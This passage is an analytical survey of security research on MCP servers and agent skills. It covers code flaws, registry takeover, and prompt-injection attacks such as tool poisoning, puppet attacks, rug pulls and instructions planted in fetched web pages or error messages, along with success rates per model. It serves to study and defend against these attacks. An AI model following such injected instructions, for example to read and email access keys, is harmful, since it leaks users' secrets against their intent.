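Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and report that the filter recognized invalid servers with 93.5 percent accuracy. But "invalid" is too strong for some of what it removed, because a template project may run and a server that only connects to one service can be both useful and very small. Users can still find and install the discarded entries, and a hostile server doesn't need many files. The 8,060 servers are a sensible sample for studying how developers build MCP servers, but they don't include everything a user might install.

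### Figures that disagree

The paper gives two totals for valid entries, 8,401 and 8,656. The body lists 16,950 servers and 363 clients, or 17,313 entries. Removing 8,890 invalid servers and 22 invalid clients leaves 8,060 servers and 341 clients, or 8,401 entries. Another passage counts 8,635 invalid servers, which would leave 8,315 servers and, with the 341 clients, 8,656 entries. The server analysis uses the 8,060 figure, so 8,401 is the total to cite. The abstract gives 17,630 raw entries without a breakdown. With any of these numbers, about half of the entries were invalid.

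Other figures in the introduction differ from those in the results:

| Subject | Introduction | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with code that may make sensitive calls | 11.2% | 4,095 (50.8%) |
| Projects in more than one registry | 41.9% | 32.3% |
| Projects in four or more registries | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Clients that use stdio | 38.1% | 339 of 341 (99.4%) |

With stdio, a client starts a server as a program on the same computer and exchanges text with it. Clients reach remote servers over the web, using either the older SSE method or the newer streamable HTTP. The client shares in the introduction (56.9 percent SSE, 38.1 percent stdio and 4.9 percent other) add up to all 341 clients, so each client seems to be counted under a single method. In the results, each client is counted under every method it supports. These counts are more useful for security because they show that nearly every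 client can start a program on the user's machine. Only 95 clients supported streamable HTTP, the method recommended in the protocol.

Neither pair of overlap figures fits the registry counts. The 8,060 servers have 19,346 listings, an average of 2.4 each, but even the introduction's higher shares allow an average of only about 2.0, unless some registries list the same server twice.

The maintenance figures have a bigger problem. Guo and colleagues report that 40.9 percent of the servers had changed in the previous 90 days, 37.2 percent had last changed earlier in the past year, and 21.9 percent had not changed for more than a year. The filter should have removed all of that last group. MCP was less than a year old when the crawl ended, so a project unchanged for over a year would be older than the protocol and could hardly be an MCP server. Wrong or missing dates might explain the 21.9 percent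 figure, but it isn't good evidence that a fifth of MCP servers are abandoned.

### Shared dependencies

JavaScript accounts for 55.0 percent of the servers and Python for 38.3 percent. The servers share many libraries of ready-made code, and Guo and colleagues warn that one serious flaw in a popular library could affect many servers at once. Their main example is Spring, a framework that most of the Java servers use and that had a severe flaw in 2022. But only 126 servers, or 1.6 percent, are in Java, so a flaw in a common JavaScript or Python library would reach many more.

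Many Python servers use pydantic and many JavaScript servers use zod, shared libraries that make servers safer by rejecting input in the wrong form. These libraries usually check only what the developer specifies, so if a developer requires only that a file name be text, the library will accept the name of a file the tool was never meant to open.

### Why a sensitive call is not a vulnerability

The Shandong team searched the servers' code for functions in five groups: network requests, running code, running system commands, handling files and inserting content into web pages. It found network requests in more than 2,700 servers, functions that run code in 1,482 and system commands in about 1,410. Network requests alone appear in a third of the servers, so the introduction's 11.2 percent must be wrong or refer to something narrower.

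*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same university, counted such calls in 2,562 MCP applications. Network functions appeared in 1,438 (56 percent) and functions that use system resources in 1,237 (48 percent). The two studies used different samples, so the higher share in the earlier one doesn't show that servers became safer.

Servers often exist to make sensitive calls. A weather server has to make network requests, and a file manager has to open and delete files. Such a call becomes a vulnerability when an outsider can make it do something the developer did not intend. A search for function names can't detect this, so its results are best used as a list of places to inspect.

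### Tracing untrusted input to a dangerous operation

The usual way to inspect those places is taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program from a source, where the data enters, to a sink, an operation that could do damage. The analysis reports a path from source to sink only if it finds no adequate sanitizer, a check that makes the data safe, along the way.

Consider an invented tool that reads the user's notes:

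```
tool read_note(name):
    path = "notes/" + name
    return read_file(path)
```

The source is `name`, which the model fills in from the conversation. The next line adds it to a folder name, and the result reaches the sink, `read_file`. Given "groceries.txt", the tool opens the right note. But file systems also accept names that mean "go up one folder", which would let the tool open a file outside the notes folder. The developer can fix this flaw, called path traversal, by having the program work out the full path and refuse to open anything outside the folder.

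The order of these steps matters because a program that checks the name too early may approve one path and then open another. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a similar flaw in Anthropic's server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server was supposed to stay inside one project folder, but it did not properly check requests against that limit until a fix in December 2025.

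Two other flaws follow the same pattern. In command injection, the input becomes part of a system command and can add further commands. In server-side request forgery, the input is a web address, and the server fetches it from inside a network that the attacker can't reach.

MCP is unusual in that the attacker may never contact the server. A malicious sentence on a web page can be enough if an agent reads the page and copies part of it into a tool's input. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the path exists in the code and whether a model would send the dangerous value.

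### The largest code audit

Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, tried to answer both questions automatically. The team, from Zhejiang University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Lanzhou University, collected 47,647 repositories (project folders) from GitHub. It kept 39,884 that contained MCP servers in Python, JavaScript or its relative TypeScript, and checked them as follows:

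1. CodeQL, a tool for finding patterns in source code, traced each tool's inputs to 367 functions that run commands, fetch web addresses or handle files.
2. A second pass worked out which of the server's tools contained each suspicious path.
3. A language model wrote requests in ordinary language that might lead an agent to use that tool with a harmful value.
4. An agent received the requests while connected to a test copy of the server, and monitors recorded what reached the dangerous functions.
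5. The system revised the requests according to how close the last attempt had come.

The team counted a flaw only if the test produced a visible effect. It excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, because the user asked for the command to be run.

The audit confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities. When the paper was written, 67 had CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalog of known software flaws. One vulnerability was in bytebot, a program with 11,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) that lets an agent operate a computer. Its tool for writing files put the requested file path into a system command without checking it, so a crafted path could run other commands with full administrator rights inside the program's container.

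That is one confirmed flaw for every 376 repositories. The true rate could be higher, because the audit covered only three kinds of flaw and could confirm them only in servers that started in a test environment. Many servers need a database or an account with another company to run. Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the 39,884 started.

The model between the attacker and the server interfered with many attacks. Agents often changed a suspicious value before sending it, for example by removing odd punctuation or replacing a strange project number with a plausible one. In one case, a harmful value got through unchanged only after several rounds of revision, and it took eight rounds to produce a visible effect. A quick test can therefore miss some flaws, but developers can't rely on these changes for protection, because an attacker who can reach a server directly can bypass the model.

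Sun and colleagues tested their audit system on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. It missed 10 of the flawed servers (7.7 percent) and wrongly flagged none of the others. But the system itself had discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 flawed servers, so it was bound to do well on those. If all 10 misses were among the other 63, the miss rate for flaws found by other people would be about 16 percent. The flaws it missed were of types it doesn't look for, such as tampering with database queries.

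Two existing scanners did much worse. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes servers without reading their code, missed 64 percent and wrongly flagged 43 percent. A scanner from Cisco missed 73 percent and wrongly flagged 25 percent. It judges servers mainly by their descriptions and settings, so it wasn't built to find the code flaws in this test.

The choice of model also affected the audit. When Claude Haiku 4.5 did the analysis and wrote the requests, the system confirmed flaws in at most 2 of the 130 servers, because the model refused to help with the attacks. With GPT-5.4-mini, it confirmed flaws in up to 88. A low count from such a system may therefore be due to model refusals.

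Counts of unconfirmed flaws are far higher. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), from New Mexico State University and the University of Hartford, ran static analysis tools on 222 Python servers and found at least one recognized type of weakness in 191 of them, or 86 percent. That is more than 300 times the rate of confirmed flaws per repository in the Zhejiang audit. *MCP-in-SoS* covered many more kinds of weakness, which explains part of the gap, but it did not run the servers to check whether the weaknesses were exploitable. The share of servers with an exploitable flaw is probably between the two rates, but neither study shows where.

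### Harmless tools that combine into an attack

A server without these flaws can still be useful to an attacker. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that combine three ordinary abilities: bringing in text from outside, reading private data and sending data out. This Zhao and Hou are not the HUST researchers with the same surnames. Their team comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the security company Chaitin.

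In their example, a user asks an agent for recent posts about a conference, and one post includes instructions addressed to AI assistants. A model that follows them uses a second tool to read a settings file that holds access keys, and a third to email the file to the attacker. All three tools work as their developers intended, and the attacker has installed nothing on the user's computer. Taint analysis of any one server would not find the problem, because the attack passes through the model and several servers.

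The team collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two registries and a public list, keeping only servers that install with a single command. A language model sorted the tools by their descriptions and three people checked its work, which left 5,666 tools (46 percent) with at least one of the three abilities. The team then used each of these tools in the code editor Cursor and, where possible, planted fake secrets for the tool to find. This confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7 percent of all tools collected) on 370 servers (27.2 percent).

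The test setup may be the main reason only 1,062 of the 5,666 tools were confirmed to work. About 30 percent of the servers needed access credentials that were hard to obtain, and others needed databases or desktop programs. Many of the unconfirmed tools probably work for people with the required credentials.

Zhao and colleagues call the confirmed tools exploitable, but they counted tools for what they can do, so the list includes an email tool that sends email and a file reader that reads files. The 27.2 percent is the share of servers that could provide one part of an attack. Assigning a CVE number would be hard because no single server is defective.

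Only two servers had all three abilities, so a user usually creates the risk by connecting several servers to the same application. The team tested ten combinations of mostly popular tools, trying each one ten times with Cursor set to run tools without asking the user. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The combination that always failed included web scraping, work planning and a music collection, which the team thinks are too unrelated for a model to chain together.

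The result also depends on the model. In a separate test of one combination across five applications, every attempt failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while more than two-thirds succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models all date from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

### What the disclosed flaws have in common

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 previously reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a study from Tongji University in Shanghai. They took 35 from CVE entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and 18 from problem reports on 100 popular GitHub projects. In 43 of the 53 (81 percent), untrusted input reached a dangerous operation, and 27 of those were command injections.

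He, Patel and Wang, who work at the payment company Visa and the security company Palo Alto Networks, did a similar search in the same period. They started from 119 CVE records and discarded those that were incomplete, mentioned the protocol only in passing, or used "MCP" to mean something else, such as a kind of chip packaging. Of the 24 that remained, only 11 concerned servers, while 8 concerned clients and 5 concerned the software kits that developers use to build both. Poor input checking contributed to 18 of the 24.

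The two studies agree on the main cause but not on the number of flaws. The Tongji team accepted 35 server flaws from 116 database records, more than three times the 11 that He and colleagues found in 119. Stricter rules for incomplete records may explain some of this. The Zhejiang audit alone produced 67 CVE numbers, more than both lists combined, so the number of published flaws depends heavily on how many people are looking. It also depends on what they look for, and there are good tools for finding input flaws. The severity ratings have a similar bias. Of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' sample, 21 were rated critical or high, but they caution that the sample is small and contains only flaws that someone chose to disclose.

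The Tongji team also tracked how maintainers responded to each report. Maintainers gave 33 of the 53 flaws high priority and fixed another 8 with less urgency. They replied to 9 reports without fixing the problem and never answered 3. Fixes took 37.3 days on average. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

The average repair of a flaw changed about 204 lines in three or four files, and 4 of the 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable. One example is Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. It would fetch any address, including pages on the server's own private network. A developer added a check for private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check had the same gaps as the project it came from.

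Shi and colleagues propose adding warnings to a tool's description and asking the model to reconsider each call before making it, a defense that requires no changes to the code. In a test on GPT-4o with 792 hostile prompts, 63.9 percent succeeded at least once without the defense and 0.13 percent with it. Most of the reduction came from asking the model to reconsider, which by itself cut the rate to 3.2 percent. Even when combined with a warning about the wrong kind of flaw, that step cut the rate to 0.5 percent. The team did not report how many legitimate requests the model refused with the defense in place. The defense also does not stop an attacker who sends requests directly to a server on the open internet.

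### Servers on the open internet

The first version of MCP had no login requirements for remote servers. A revision in March 2025 adopted OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person log in and grant a program limited access to an account. Many servers still require no login or check only a fixed key.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University and Central South University, counted remote MCP servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They used two search engines that index internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. This left 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand, and only one was not an MCP server.

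Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55 percent required no login, 30.45 percent used OAuth and 29 percent used a fixed token or key. The team checked a random sample of the servers without a login and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had left without a login by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

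Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common flaw affected 96.6 percent of the servers and involved a feature that lets any client program register itself. The team's reports led to nine CVE numbers. The finding that every server was flawed applies only to these 119, which make up 5 percent of the OAuth servers. The team chose servers that allowed automatic registration, then dropped 316 that had strict company access controls and were probably among the better protected. It also dropped 387 of 1,118 candidates as duplicates of other servers. If duplicates are as common in the full set of 7,973 servers, that set represents far fewer separate services.

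Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, went further in *Exposed by Design* by testing how live servers behaved. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and a purpose-built program audited 414 of them. Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities, of which 19 were public when the paper appeared and the rest were still under a 90-day embargo to give maintainers time to fix them. Padilla does not report how many servers had these vulnerabilities, so 68 out of 414 cannot be read as the share of vulnerable servers.

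| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| Without OAuth | 5,545 (69.6%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
| Without any login check | 3,233 (40.6%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

The 91.8 percent includes servers that ask for a key, so it is not the share that anyone can use, although Padilla found that some keys were empty or easy to guess. In the one scan that recorded open access, 106 of 464 servers let a caller use their tools without any credential. The 91.8 percent probably also overstates the share of servers without OAuth, because Padilla's audit left out servers that answered the first message with a login error, and those are the most likely to use OAuth.

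Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run system commands on servers without access controls. Sun and colleagues would have excluded such tools because running commands is their purpose. Both choices make sense, since a command tool on a person's own laptop works as its owner intends, but the same tool at a public address may let anyone run commands. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and input fields, so some may run in disposable environments where a stranger could do little harm.

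Only one person did the study's manual checking. Nobody has measured the accuracy of the program's separate tests, so the 68 reviewed reports are more reliable than the paper's larger counts by type of flaw. The paper's comparison with earlier work wrongly lists the Fudan and Zhejiang studies as having disclosed nothing to developers.

Testing live servers also raises different ethical issues from auditing code. Guo and colleagues read public files without contacting any server, whereas Padilla sent test attacks to other people's working systems. One attack, a harmless-looking database query, made a server return more records than it should have. The paper says Padilla kept none of the data and stopped once a flaw was evident.

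Of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6 percent) did not respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this to developers who put up servers briefly and then take them down. Scan failures could produce the same result, and the number of confirmed servers went from 72 to 140 to 464 to 296 in nine days, which is too erratic to reflect only real changes. Of the 41 servers with the most severe rating, only 9 had disappeared, and even those may not have been fixed, since an owner can put the same code back online at a new address.

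## Testing how a malicious MCP server reaches users

Code audits mostly look for mistakes by honest developers, but a malicious developer can attack deliberately through the server's code or the tool descriptions that enter the model's input. To do harm, the server still has to get into a registry, attract a user and manipulate the model. Researchers have built malicious servers to test how hard these steps are.

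### Threats over a server's life

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), Hou, Zhao and two co-authors at HUST divide a server's life into four stages and group 16 threats by the stage where each originates.

| Stage | Threats that originate there | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Look-alike server names; tools with identical names; descriptions that persuade the model to prefer a tool; hidden instructions in descriptions (tool poisoning); a server that turns hostile later (rug pull); interference with another server's tools; command injection | Malicious developer |
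| Deployment | Fake installers | Outside attacker |
| Operation | Instructions hidden in outside content (indirect prompt injection) | Outside attacker |
| Operation | Stolen credentials; escape from an isolated environment; abuse of several tools in a chain; unauthorized access | Malicious user |
| Maintenance | Old versions with known flaws; permissions that outlast their purpose; settings that become unsafe over time | Security flaws |

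Tool poisoning and rug pulls cause harm during operation, but the researchers list them under creation because a check at that stage could stop them. The "source" column is less reliable, since it attributes command injection to malicious developers, although most of the cases auditors have found look like carelessness.

The researchers built a working example of each threat in an isolated environment. In one, a model had to choose between a genuine server called "github-mcp" and an impostor called "mcp-github". It picked the impostor, which saved the user's code as requested but also sent the user's access token to the attacker. In another, a model had three tools that added two numbers and chose the one whose description claimed it was the best. The researchers left measuring success rates to later work.

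Other lists are longer, with 31 attack types in *MCPXKIT* (2025) and 38 threat patterns in a catalog summarized in *MCPThreatHive* (2026). The totals depend on how finely each team divides the attacks, so a longer list is not evidence of greater danger.

### Four attacks by a server's owner

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, followed a hostile server from upload to attack. The team came from Sichuan University, Sun Yat-sen University, the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, Zhejiang University and the financial technology company Ant Group. It studied four attacks, each of which exploits a different kind of trust:

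- Tool poisoning exploits the difference between what the user and the model can see. The host may show the user a short version of a tool's description while the model receives all of it, including instructions the user would reject.
- A puppet attack exploits the host's single list of tools from all servers. A hostile server's description changes how the model uses a trusted server's tools, for example by redirecting a cryptocurrency payment.
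- A rug pull exploits a decision the user has already made. The server behaves well until people have installed it, and then its owner changes it.
- An attack through malicious external resources exploits the content that a tool fetches. The server's code and descriptions are clean, but the web page or service it consults contains instructions for the model.

Inspecting a server before installation could reveal tool poisoning or a puppet attack, but not a change its owner makes later or instructions on someone else's website.

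### Getting into a registry

Song and colleagues submitted one test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama, which listed more than 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers respectively in June 2025. The server's weather tool called a suspicious function whose name differed by one letter from that of an innocent one. The function did nothing harmful, but the project's documentation stated that the server simulated malicious behavior.

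All three sites accepted the server without a warning, and Glama labeled it "safe to use". Evidently no reviewer or program at these sites acted on the documentation. The test is weaker evidence about code checks, because the code contained no harmful operation for a scanner to find. One server is also too few to estimate how often a site would catch a real attack.

Song and colleagues report that the registries store a link to the developer's GitHub project instead of a copy of the code. Li and Gao, who studied the registries at the same time, however, describe Smithery as hosting files itself. Where a registry has only a link, a check at submission does not cover changes the owner makes later.

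The HUST researchers report that MCP.so had no formal security or identity checks. In a random sample of 300 of its listings, they found 30 unrelated to the protocol and 18 unfinished or unavailable. Another catalog, mcp-get, verified and signed its servers but had only 59.

An attacker may be able to take over an existing listing instead of submitting a new server. Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries and checked who controlled the GitHub accounts behind the listings. In the four registries that mainly link to outside code, 1,379 links were dead. GitHub lets anyone claim the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and 212 of the dead links pointed to account names that were available. Whoever claimed one could recreate the project, and the registry would present it as the original developer's work.

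Another 304 listings are under abandoned old account names, which brings the number that someone could take over to 516, or about 1 percent of the 52,539 listings in those four registries. Li and Gao did not register any of the names and report no case of an attacker doing so.

They also found nine GitHub access tokens among 5,659 sample configurations that developers had posted on MCP.so. Five still worked in July 2025. An attacker could use such a token to rewrite the developer's project. MCP.so did not answer their report, but when they checked again they found only one token, which had expired.

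The official MCP registry has a similar problem with dead links. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan of Texas Tech University collected all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 17,190 that gave a usable GitHub repository address, 2,548 (15 percent) pointed to a repository that no longer resolved. Kraishan did not check whether anyone could claim the GitHub accounts in those addresses.

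### How many hostile descriptions turned up

Li and Gao also scanned servers and found 833 with vulnerable code and 18 with suspicious tool descriptions. The scan covered only the four linking registries and could not extract tools from every server there, so neither number is a share of the 67,057. The paper reports that 4.4 percent of the servers from MCP.so and 1.2 percent of those from MCP Store were vulnerable. The 833 is a sum over the four registries, so it may count some servers more than once.

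The scanner looked for suspicious descriptions by searching for phrases that tell the model to disregard earlier instructions and for labels meant to get its attention. Most of the 18 servers were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about attacks. Five others directed the model to another tool, such as one that clears an email from the inbox. That can go wrong if two tools share a name, but it is not an attack. None of the 18 was clearly written to harm its users.

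Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The paper gives an upper limit of 0.027 percent for the true rate, but this is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. With that base, the limit would be about 0.09 percent. Even that figure covers only openly worded instructions, since a search for known patterns misses disguised ones. A remote server can also send descriptions that differ from its published code.

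Both scans suggest that crude tool poisoning was rare in public registries. They can't rule out a few careful attackers, who would avoid the phrases scanners look for.

### Whether people can spot a hostile server

Registries could matter less if users were good at judging servers. Song and colleagues tested users' judgment with 20 people, mostly developers, researchers and students, 18 of whom knew something about MCP. The researchers built an imitation registry of 13 servers (the paper's introduction says 12), including four malicious ones, one for each attack.

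The participants first chose servers for a trip-planning agent, without any warning. They picked 3.15 servers on average, and 15 of the 20 participants picked at least one hostile server. A person choosing three of the 13 servers at random would do so about 71 percent of the time, so the participants did about as well as chance. This suggests that nothing they looked at helped them avoid the hostile servers. The task may also have pushed them toward one, since the tool-poisoning server posed as a weather service and a trip planner needs weather information.

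Then the researchers revealed that four of the servers were malicious and asked participants to identify them. One participant found all four, eight found none, and the average was 1.15. Someone naming four servers at random would find 1.23 on average. The paper does not report how many harmless servers participants named, so it is unclear how much better than guessing anyone did. The six participants with a security role found 2.2 on average and the other 14 found 0.7, so expertise probably helped.

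Finally, participants learned which servers were malicious and had to explain how each attack worked. Nobody explained all four, and only one person explained the rug pull. The rug pull result partly reflects a limit of the task, because a real rug pull would leave little to find before the server changed.

The percentages are rough because the study had 20 participants, recruited through universities and acquaintances. Ordinary users would probably do worse, since 14 participants relied mainly on reading source code.

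At least 14 participants also said that star ratings, verification icons and similar signs made them more trusting. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses the scanner found in its code. Popular servers had fewer serious findings after adjustment for code size and age, but a user can't easily make that adjustment. The scan also measured careless code, and nobody knows whether stars help identify a hostile owner.

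### Servers that change after installation

Even a correct judgment at installation can go out of date. By August 2026, 8,900 servers in the official registry had more than one published version. Kraishan compared successive versions on the three things the registry records: the server's description, the software packages to install, and the web addresses of remote servers.

More than half of these servers (51.1 percent) had changed at least one of the three. For 40.6 percent, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or the destination changed while every identifier stayed the same. The study counts any rewritten description as a silent change, and 3,242 servers, about nine in ten of the silent group, had one. The 40.6 percent therefore mostly reflects edits to the listing text, many of which must be harmless.

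More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2 percent) moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their name in the registry. The protocol would not notify anyone who had already installed one of these servers. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The rate among servers that have a remote address is probably well above 4.2 percent, because only 36 percent of the version records list one.

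The census misses tool definitions, the text that matters most for tool poisoning. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contains them, so a server's owner can rewrite what the model reads without leaving a trace in the registry.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in the code scan. Kraishan suggests that both problems reflect a less mature development process. Project size may also contribute, since larger projects had more findings and may change more often. This comparison did not adjust for size.

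Changes reach users quickly. Among servers that changed, the median server did so on the day it was first published. Song and colleagues report that npx and uvx, two common commands for starting local servers, can fetch a fresh copy each time. Li and Gao found that hosts also load new descriptions without validating them when they restart or reconnect to a server.

No study covered here measured how often a rug pull works from start to finish. Song and colleagues left rug pulls out of their attack tests, reasoning that once the tool's description has changed, the attack is the same as tool poisoning or a puppet attack. That is reasonable for testing how the model responds, but it doesn't test whether a user would notice the change.

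Developers have proposed signing tool definitions cryptographically so that software can detect alterations. According to the online *mcp vulnerability catalog*, one such proposal closed in July 2025 without being added to the protocol's specification. A signature would expose a takeover by an outsider, but a hostile owner could sign the altered version too. Kraishan recommends that hosts remember each server's address and package and alert the user when either changes, which would require no action by the registry.

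### Whether the model goes along

Installing a hostile server has no effect unless its code is harmful or the model acts on its text. Song and colleagues tested five models with three of their attacks. Their percentages are consistent with 30 attempts for each combination of model and attack, though one passage in the paper gives 10.

| Model | Tool poisoning | Puppet attack | Malicious external resources | Average |
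|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 70% | 93% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 77% | 87% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0% | 83% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| All five | 64% | 52% | 81% | 66% |

The team counted an attack as successful if the model did anything unauthorized or gave a wrong answer, so the successful attacks differ widely in severity. In one test, the hostile description had the model report a cryptocurrency's price as 10 percent lower than it was, on the pretext of protecting the user. A model that follows this instruction might still refuse to hand over a password.

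The paper emphasizes that the models seldom refused, with an average refusal rate of 22 percent, though GPT-4o refused every puppet attack. In the puppet tests, the success and refusal rates add up to 100 percent for every model, so the team may have counted every failed attempt as a refusal. Llama followed the hostile instructions only 10 percent of the time in the tool-poisoning tests, but caution doesn't explain this, since it refused just 13 percent of the time and otherwise simply failed. The researchers attribute the failures to its weak ability to use tools.

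Li and Gao ran their own tool-poisoning tests in four hosts: Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. They tested attacks meant to misuse the host's own tools, extract the contents of the request to the model, or misuse other servers' tools. They ran each combination only five times and caution against reading the results as general success rates. Averaged over hosts and goals, though, the results are close to those from China.

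| Model family | Song and colleagues | Li and Gao |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% |
| Claude (3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4) | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 40% |

Two teams using different hostile servers found similar differences, so these probably come from the models. In some runs, Gemini's displayed reasoning identified the instructions as abnormal, but the model followed them anyway.

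Instructions worked even better when Li and Gao put them in a fake error message that the tool returned after a failed call. Their average success rate on GPT-4o rose from 40 to 69 percent. Checking tool descriptions before installation can't catch these instructions, because they appear only when the tool runs.

Song and colleagues conclude that models that use tools well are more vulnerable. They tested only five models, too few to establish this, but a larger test found the same pattern. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, ran 12 kinds of attack on nine agents using 405 real tools, in 2,000 attack instances. The stronger models were more vulnerable because they were better at calling tools and following instructions. The benchmark therefore includes a score that weighs security against performance, so that an agent doesn't look safe merely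 because it can't do much.

Newer models are not always easier to attack, however. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attacks in the toolchain tests by Zhao and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so training against such attacks may matter more than general ability. Song and colleagues tested even older models, as did Li and Gao, so the success rates they report are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker would rewrite them for the victim's model.

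### What the host checks

Hosts could limit the harm from a misled model by checking its decisions, but Li and Gao found that the four hosts passed tool descriptions to the model unchanged and mostly ran whatever tool it named. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) traces the problem to the protocol's design, which puts descriptions, data and instructions in one context without strong separation.

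Some failures occurred outside the model. When two servers each offered a tool called "send_email", Cursor ran the one that came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. An attacker could exploit this by getting a tool with the same name listed earlier. Cursor acknowledged the behavior but classified it as a functional issue. Claude Desktop was the only host that blocked any suspicious calls, but in some cases it displayed a refusal and ran the tool anyway.

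A malicious server can also attack the software that connects to it. *MCPThreatHive* cites a flaw in mcp-remote, a widely used program for reaching remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the connecting computer in a way no model could have prevented.

Research has focused more on attacks than on where to stop them. *MCP-DPT* (2026) compared six earlier papers on MCP security and found that none groups threats by the component that should defend against them.

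### Consent prompts and what users notice

The usual reply to these attacks is that the user stays in control. Hosts ask for confirmation before each tool call by default, and some display every tool with its description, so a user who reads the details could stop many of the attacks. For example, anyone who sees a request to add two numbers alongside a request to read a private key file should find the combination odd.

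In Li and Gao's tests, every host except Cline collapsed a tool call's inputs and results by default. They tried an attack much like the puppet attack, in which a hostile tool's description changed the recipient of an email that the user had asked a trusted tool to send. The hostile tool never ran, so the only clue was the changed address in the collapsed details. The attack worked in most combinations of model and host.

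Displaying the descriptions does not fully solve the problem either. According to the *mcp vulnerability catalog*, the security company Trail of Bits showed in April 2025 that formatting codes could hide part of a description from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the model still read it. The demonstration used an early version, and a host can fix this by removing the codes.

There is little direct evidence on whether users notice what a prompt shows them. In interviews with Song and colleagues, nine of the 20 participants said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses. Five habitually switched on a mode that runs tools without asking. One participant, who had found all four hostile servers, reported checking the first couple of times and then deciding to "just approve everything by default".

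The users in these studies described their own habits. Nobody observed them responding to real prompts while a hostile server was running, so the share who would catch an attack is unknown. An agent can call dozens of tools within minutes, so even careful users are likely to miss some calls.

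## Telling malicious agent skills from risky ones

Agent skills run on the user's own machine, as local MCP servers do, but they have spread much faster. Anthropic introduced them in Claude Code in October 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents support the same format. Community registries index skills from public GitHub projects, typically without reviewing their security. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,082 skills in December 2025 from skillsmp.com, one of two registries it used. A month later, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by a second team that included some of the same people, collected 73,193 from the same site. Both studies used the same two registries, but their results were very different because the first counted suspicious skills and the second counted confirmed attacks.

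### One skill in four flagged

The December team came from the security company Quantstamp, Tianjin University in China, and universities in Singapore and Australia. It used text-matching rules and language models to search 31,132 skills for 14 patterns, and flagged 8,126 of the skills (26.1 percent).

The team called these skills vulnerable, a label that covers three things its method can't tell apart: code written to harm users, careless code, and patterns that could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. The label applies to a skill with hidden instructions to send the user's files elsewhere, and also to one that installs a software library without specifying an exact version, because a later release could be hostile. Tools for testing a network's defenses often get the label too, because they have to behave like attacks.

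The team also rated the severity of each pattern in advance, and about 5.2 percent of the skills had at least one pattern that it considered a strong sign of malicious intent. The team's detector had a precision of 86.7 percent on 200 skills that two researchers labeled by hand. But the researchers labeled skills as vulnerable in this broad sense, so even perfect precision would not mean the flagged skills were malicious.

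### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues set out to separate malice from risk. The team, mostly from Griffith University, narrowed down its 98,380 skills in three steps:

1. Text-matching rules searched the scripts and instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read the instructions for manipulative language that rules would miss. This left 4,287 skills.
2. The team ran each of these three to five times with different inputs, in an isolated container with fake keys planted as bait. It recorded network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. In 762 cases it saw at least one warning sign, such as a connection to a server that the skill's documentation did not mention.
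3. Two researchers separately compared what each of the 762 skills did with what it claimed to do. They counted a skill as malicious only if both considered that at least probable. This left 157.

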